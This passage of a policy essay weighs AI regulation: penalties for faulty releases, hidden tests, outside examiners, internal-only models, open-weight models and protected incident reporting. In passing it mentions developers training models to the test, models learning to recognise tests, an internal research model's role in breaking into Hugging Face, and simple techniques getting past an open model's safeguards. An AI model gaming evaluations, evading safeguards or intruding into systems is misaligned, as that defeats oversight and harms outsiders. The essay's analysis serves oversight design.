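The table also assumes that the developer passes the test by removing faults. The developer could instead train the model on similar questions until it passes, without fixing the underlying problem. If this is easy enough, a higher penalty can make releases less safe. Suppose such training costs $30 million and always works. With a $100 million penalty, honest testing costs about $25 million, including expected penalties, so the developer tests honestly. With a $200 million penalty, honest testing costs about $32 million, so the developer trains to the test instead, and the chance of a serious fault goes back to 90%.

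### Hidden tests, outside examiners and later penalties

**Hidden tests** make the developer spread its effort across more kinds of fault, because it doesn't know which ones the examiner will look for. In the example, a hidden test leads to about as much testing as the published one but leaves fewer faults. But a developer that submits ten versions of a model learns something about the test from each result, so examiners would have to keep writing new ones. They also have to keep the model from recognizing the test, which is harder. Building tests from real incidents and ordinary user requests would help.

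**Outside examiners** can disagree with the developer if they see enough of its private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of this data than the October review. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

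Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the wider assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Anthropic could also have blocked publication of the October review, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Trade secrets are a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but a regulator that imposes penalties would need to see it and should not let the developer decide what the examiner may report.

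Examiners can also end up improving only the developer's report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic sent a revised version within three weeks, and METR planned a second review to cover the changes. A clearer report is useful, but a developer can write one without changing the model. Cyber insurers, whose security requirements were shallow, had much the same problem.

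**Penalties for faults found later** can work without a specification, because nobody has to describe the fault before release. The developer also can't train for them as it can for a test, and the medical device lawsuits suggest that such penalties can improve products. But payment is uncertain and slow. Penalties work best alongside a test, as in the last row of the table, where even a one-in-ten chance of paying damages gives the developer a reason to look for faults that the published test doesn't cover.

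### Whether a lasting cost would pay for better methods

Much of the benefit might come from new ways of finding faults. Suppose research halves the cost of finding them, so that k in the original testing model falls from $20 million to $10 million. A developer facing a respin-sized cost would cut its testing from $30 million to $22 million, and the chance of a serious fault would fall from 20% to 10%. Together, these changes would save it about $18 million per release. A developer facing only a $1 million rollback would save nothing, because it wouldn't test with either method.

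At four major releases a year, the first developer would save $72 million annually, so a $150 million research programme would pay for itself in a little over two years. The investment makes sense only if the developer expects the penalty to last. If it thinks the next Congress will repeal the law, it will probably keep using its existing tests.

Chip firms share this expense by buying simulation and formal verification tools from specialist companies, which can spread research costs over many customers. An independent supplier of AI tests could do the same, and would have less reason than a developer to keep a good method from other developers.

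Better tools did not raise the rate of first-silicon success, probably in part because designers used them to attempt harder chips. AI developers may likewise use better tests to justify giving their models longer tasks and wider access. Customers would benefit, but the number of serious faults might not fall. It is also uncertain whether any research programme could halve the cost of finding faults in a system that nobody can fully specify.

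### Telling better testing from paperwork

To find out how developers respond to a penalty, a regulator could split a large set of tests at random, publish one half and hide the other. If the failure rate then dropped equally on both halves, developers would be finding and removing faults, but if it dropped only on the published half, they would be training to the test. The regulator would also have to compare the hidden results with incidents after release, in case models had learned to recognise the tests in both halves.

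Counting faulty releases would take much longer. To reliably detect a fall in the share of faulty releases from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 90 releases from before the penalty and 90 from after it. Five developers each making four major releases a year would take four and a half years to produce the second 90, and their models would have changed greatly by then.

Planting known faults would be a faster way to measure testing. Chip teams sometimes insert bugs into a design to see whether their tests catch them. An examiner could similarly train hidden faults into copies of a model, give the copies to the developer's testers, and count how many faults they find. Doing this before and after a penalty took effect would directly measure any change in the quality of testing, which the studies of planes, drugs and cars could not do.

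## Where development goes when public release becomes costly

A developer facing a new penalty may be able to avoid whatever triggers it instead of testing better or writing longer reports. If public release triggers the penalty, the developer can keep the model for its own use or release it only in some countries. Customers may then turn to suppliers whom the law can't reach. If knowing about a fault triggers the penalty, the developer can avoid looking for faults or keep quiet about them.

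### Keeping the model inside the company

Suppose a model is worth $200 million to its developer for in-house research and coding, and selling access would bring in another $80 million. With a respin-sized penalty for each fault, testing and expected faults take $50 million of the sales revenue, so release still earns the developer $30 million. If the government adds the flat $40 million release fee, release loses $10 million. The developer then keeps the model in-house, where it is still worth $200 million but the penalty no longer gives the developer a reason to test it.

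Developers already run strong models that they don't sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic heavily uses a model it calls Model 2 for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no current plans to release it. The company describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains in the ordinary course of research, so the cost of release doesn't seem to be the reason Anthropic hasn't released it.

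Internal-only models became a more serious prospect in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe debates at both companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models.

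These employees' debate shows that people at both companies consider an internal-only model practical. It doesn't show that regulation leads companies to keep models internal, because the employees are worried about danger, not legal costs. A complete retreat from the market seems unlikely, because sales pay for the computing. A developer would more likely keep its best model to itself for some months while selling a weaker one, or sell products made with the best model, an approach that Mills reports some people see as a solution.

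Anthropic is right that an internal model can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives reasons to expect more such incidents. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and give them permissions that no customer gets, such as starting training runs. There are also no outside users to notice when something goes wrong.

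### Which rules cover internal use

The table compares four kinds of rule, using Kwon and Casper's analysis from January 2026 for the first three.

| Rule | What it requires for an internal-only model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer reviews catastrophic risk before using the model "extensively", and regularly sends the state a confidential summary | Neither law defines "extensively", and the state doesn't get the underlying data |
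| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a federal bill) | The developer hands over code, data and weights if the Energy Department requests them | The department has to know whom to ask, and the ban on deployment applies only outside the developer's custody |
| EU AI Act | Possibly much the same duties as for a released model | Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies |
| Tort law | The developer may have to pay if the model harms outsiders | The victims have to trace the harm |

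Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty under the California law from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. In the testing model, a $1 million penalty is too small to justify any testing.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside the company that built them. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most internal models, because it treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even for the provider's own use. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges reads the same passage as generally excluding internal use, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products might well count as essential to them.

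Of the five mechanisms, only strict liability covers internal models without a new legal trigger, and only if the law doesn't limit it to products supplied to others. Warranties don't apply because there is no customer. Approval and compulsory insurance could work if they were required earlier, at training or first internal use. If the $40 million fee in the example were due at first internal use, the developer would owe it whether or not it released the model, so release would be worthwhile again.

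The start of training is easier to define than first internal use, because a law can set a threshold for computing power. But there is no model to test at that point, so an authority could check only the developer's security, plans and earlier models. A model can be tested by the time it is first used internally, but Kwon and Casper point out that it may drift from experiment to routine work without a clear moment of deployment, while the developer keeps modifying it. A better trigger might be granting a model a specific permission, such as letting it change production code or start a training run without a person's approval for the first time.

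An earlier trigger would slow research as well as sales. If a developer trains many exploratory versions, most reviews would cover models that nobody planned to sell or rely on. Examiners would also need access to the company's most valuable secrets. Disclosure is a less burdensome first step. The group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making firms tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

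### Products withheld from the European Union

A developer can also release a model everywhere except where the rules are costly. Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU and usually blamed its laws. Other evidence supports some of these explanations more strongly than the rest.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch | Privacy questions from Ireland's regulator | The regulator confirmed that it was still waiting for information |
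| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived about five months after the US launch in October 2024 | Competition rules that might force Apple to open its system to rivals | Macs, which those rules didn't cover, got the features in the EU in October 2024 |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta's licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from September 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation | Meta did not exclude Britain, which has nearly the same privacy law |
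| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, under three months late | No detailed reason | Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, also had to wait |

Bard is the clearest case because the regulator itself described the problem. The comparison between iPhones and Macs is good evidence that competition law influenced Apple. However, Apple alone decided what the law required, and it was arguing with the European Commission about it at the time. Meta's treatment of Britain suggests that it feared EU authorities' enforcement of the privacy law more than the law's content. Meta was also campaigning against EU regulation, which gave it a reason to exaggerate.

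These cases show that large companies will give up months of sales in a market of about 450 million people because of legal uncertainty, though most of the absences were short. They aren't evidence that a duty to test or a penalty for faults has the same effect, because the disputes were about privacy and competition, and all four products appeared before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

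A developer can easily exclude the EU by contract. Weil, Gotshal & Manges advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to rule out use in the EU in their contracts. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that under the Commission's guidelines a developer stays responsible for a model that others build into their products unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. Excluding a market means losing its sales, so a rule in one American state would be easier to avoid this way than a federal one.

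Governments could reduce this kind of avoidance by agreeing on common tests, so that a developer that passed in one country wouldn't have to repeat them in another. They could also tell a company before launch whether its product complies. Both remedies suit approval better than liability, since no agency can promise how a court will rule. But negotiating common tests would take years, and a fault they missed would reach every country that relied on them.

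### Open weights and developers abroad

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The leading companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the gap to their internal models could be larger.

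If a rule had delayed every closed release by 60 days, Kimi would have been 33 days behind what customers could buy. A delay of just over three months would have removed the gap. The effect might be smaller if open-weight developers learn from the answers of released closed models, because the rule would then slow them too.

A small price increase probably won't make many more customers switch to open-weight models. The open-weight GLM-5.2 lists at $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Hugging Face study. Customers who still pay the higher price must value something else, so raising it by 5% to fund better testing would give few of them a new reason to leave. Losing access to the newest abilities might give them one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*,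 judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that built Anthropic's revenue, so switching is now realistic for much ordinary work.

The gap seems to be wider for hacking, one of the abilities that approval rules are meant to control. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Anthropic's experience suggests a slightly shorter lead. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong hacking abilities, and that simple techniques got past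 its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but the basic point doesn't depend on their exact figures. Withholding a dangerous model gives defenders some months to prepare, and a rule that delayed only domestic developers would do no more.

Liability has little effect on developers abroad. An American court can award damages against a Chinese company, but victims will struggle to collect them if it has no assets in the United States. The proposed five-year responsibility for released weights would therefore affect Amazon much more than Moonshot, and the stronger Chinese models would stay available.

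The law can reach the companies that import or host these models. The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer, so many businesses rent access from a hosting company. A law could require the host to insure the model, submit it for approval or pay for harm it causes, as importers must under the EU's new product liability rules. Approval would be cheaper in one respect than for a closed model. Published weights don't change, so one examination could cover every host until somebody modified the model.

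A host didn't train the model and may earn little from it, so some hosts would drop foreign models rather than accept the duty, just as suppliers of implant materials left their market. Customers would lose cheap alternatives, and closed developers would gain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open weights and would benefit from stricter scrutiny of them. The same objection applies more strongly to a complete ban, which Washington debated this year and decided against, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

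Duties on companies that host AI models work well for insurance, warranties and liability in ordinary business use, where the customer wants a reliable supplier. These duties do little to stop criminals, who can run the model weights on their own servers or use a host in another country.

### Faults that developers would rather not find

Suppose a released model has a 30% chance of containing a serious fault, and a $1 million investigation would reveal it. A developer that knows of such a fault must report it and suspend the model for 50 days, which costs $101 million. If the developer doesn't investigate, outsiders discover a fault that exists 10% of the time, at the same cost to the developer. On average, investigating costs the developer about $31 million and not investigating costs about $3 million.

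A developer that has already found the fault has a similar reason to hide it. It will report the fault only if the total cost of being caught hiding it is more than about $1 billion. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to one in two, about $200 million would be enough. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks, but amendments removed its protection for contractors. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. However, a penalty for concealment doesn't affect a developer that never looked for the fault.

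The other approach is to make prompt reporting low-risk, as aviation has done since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes names from them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

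Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made failing to report an aviation incident an offence and protected people who did report from punishment. Its air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The number of incidents can't have risen that much in a year, so controllers must previously have left most of them unreported. Many of the new reports probably concerned minor incidents, and fatal crashes are too rare in one small country to show whether the reports prevented any.

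Companies can abuse this protection. The FAA also lets airlines avoid penalties if they disclose their own violations and stop them at once. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that 46 of its planes had missed required inspections for cracks, then flew them on about 1,450 more flights before finishing the inspections. An FAA supervisor did not intervene. Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

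For AI, the hard part is deciding how much to forgive. In the example, reporting a fault has to cost the developer less than about $7 million for the investigation to be worth its cost. But if every fault cost that little, the developer would have no reason to test before release. The aviation rule suggests a compromise in which the developer faces no fines or suspensions for a fault it reports and repairs before anyone is hurt, but remains fully liable for actual harm. The developer would still have a reason to test for faults that could do harm before anyone noticed them.

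California lawmakers, by contrast, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, which leaves out near misses, according to the Assembly analysis. Ziosi recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and protected reports of near misses would be one way to get it.

This protection works best alongside approval or recall, because the authority that receives the report, or one that works with it, can waive the penalty. It fits liability less well, because a regulator can't stop a victim from using the report in court. Lawmakers could forbid that use, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence.
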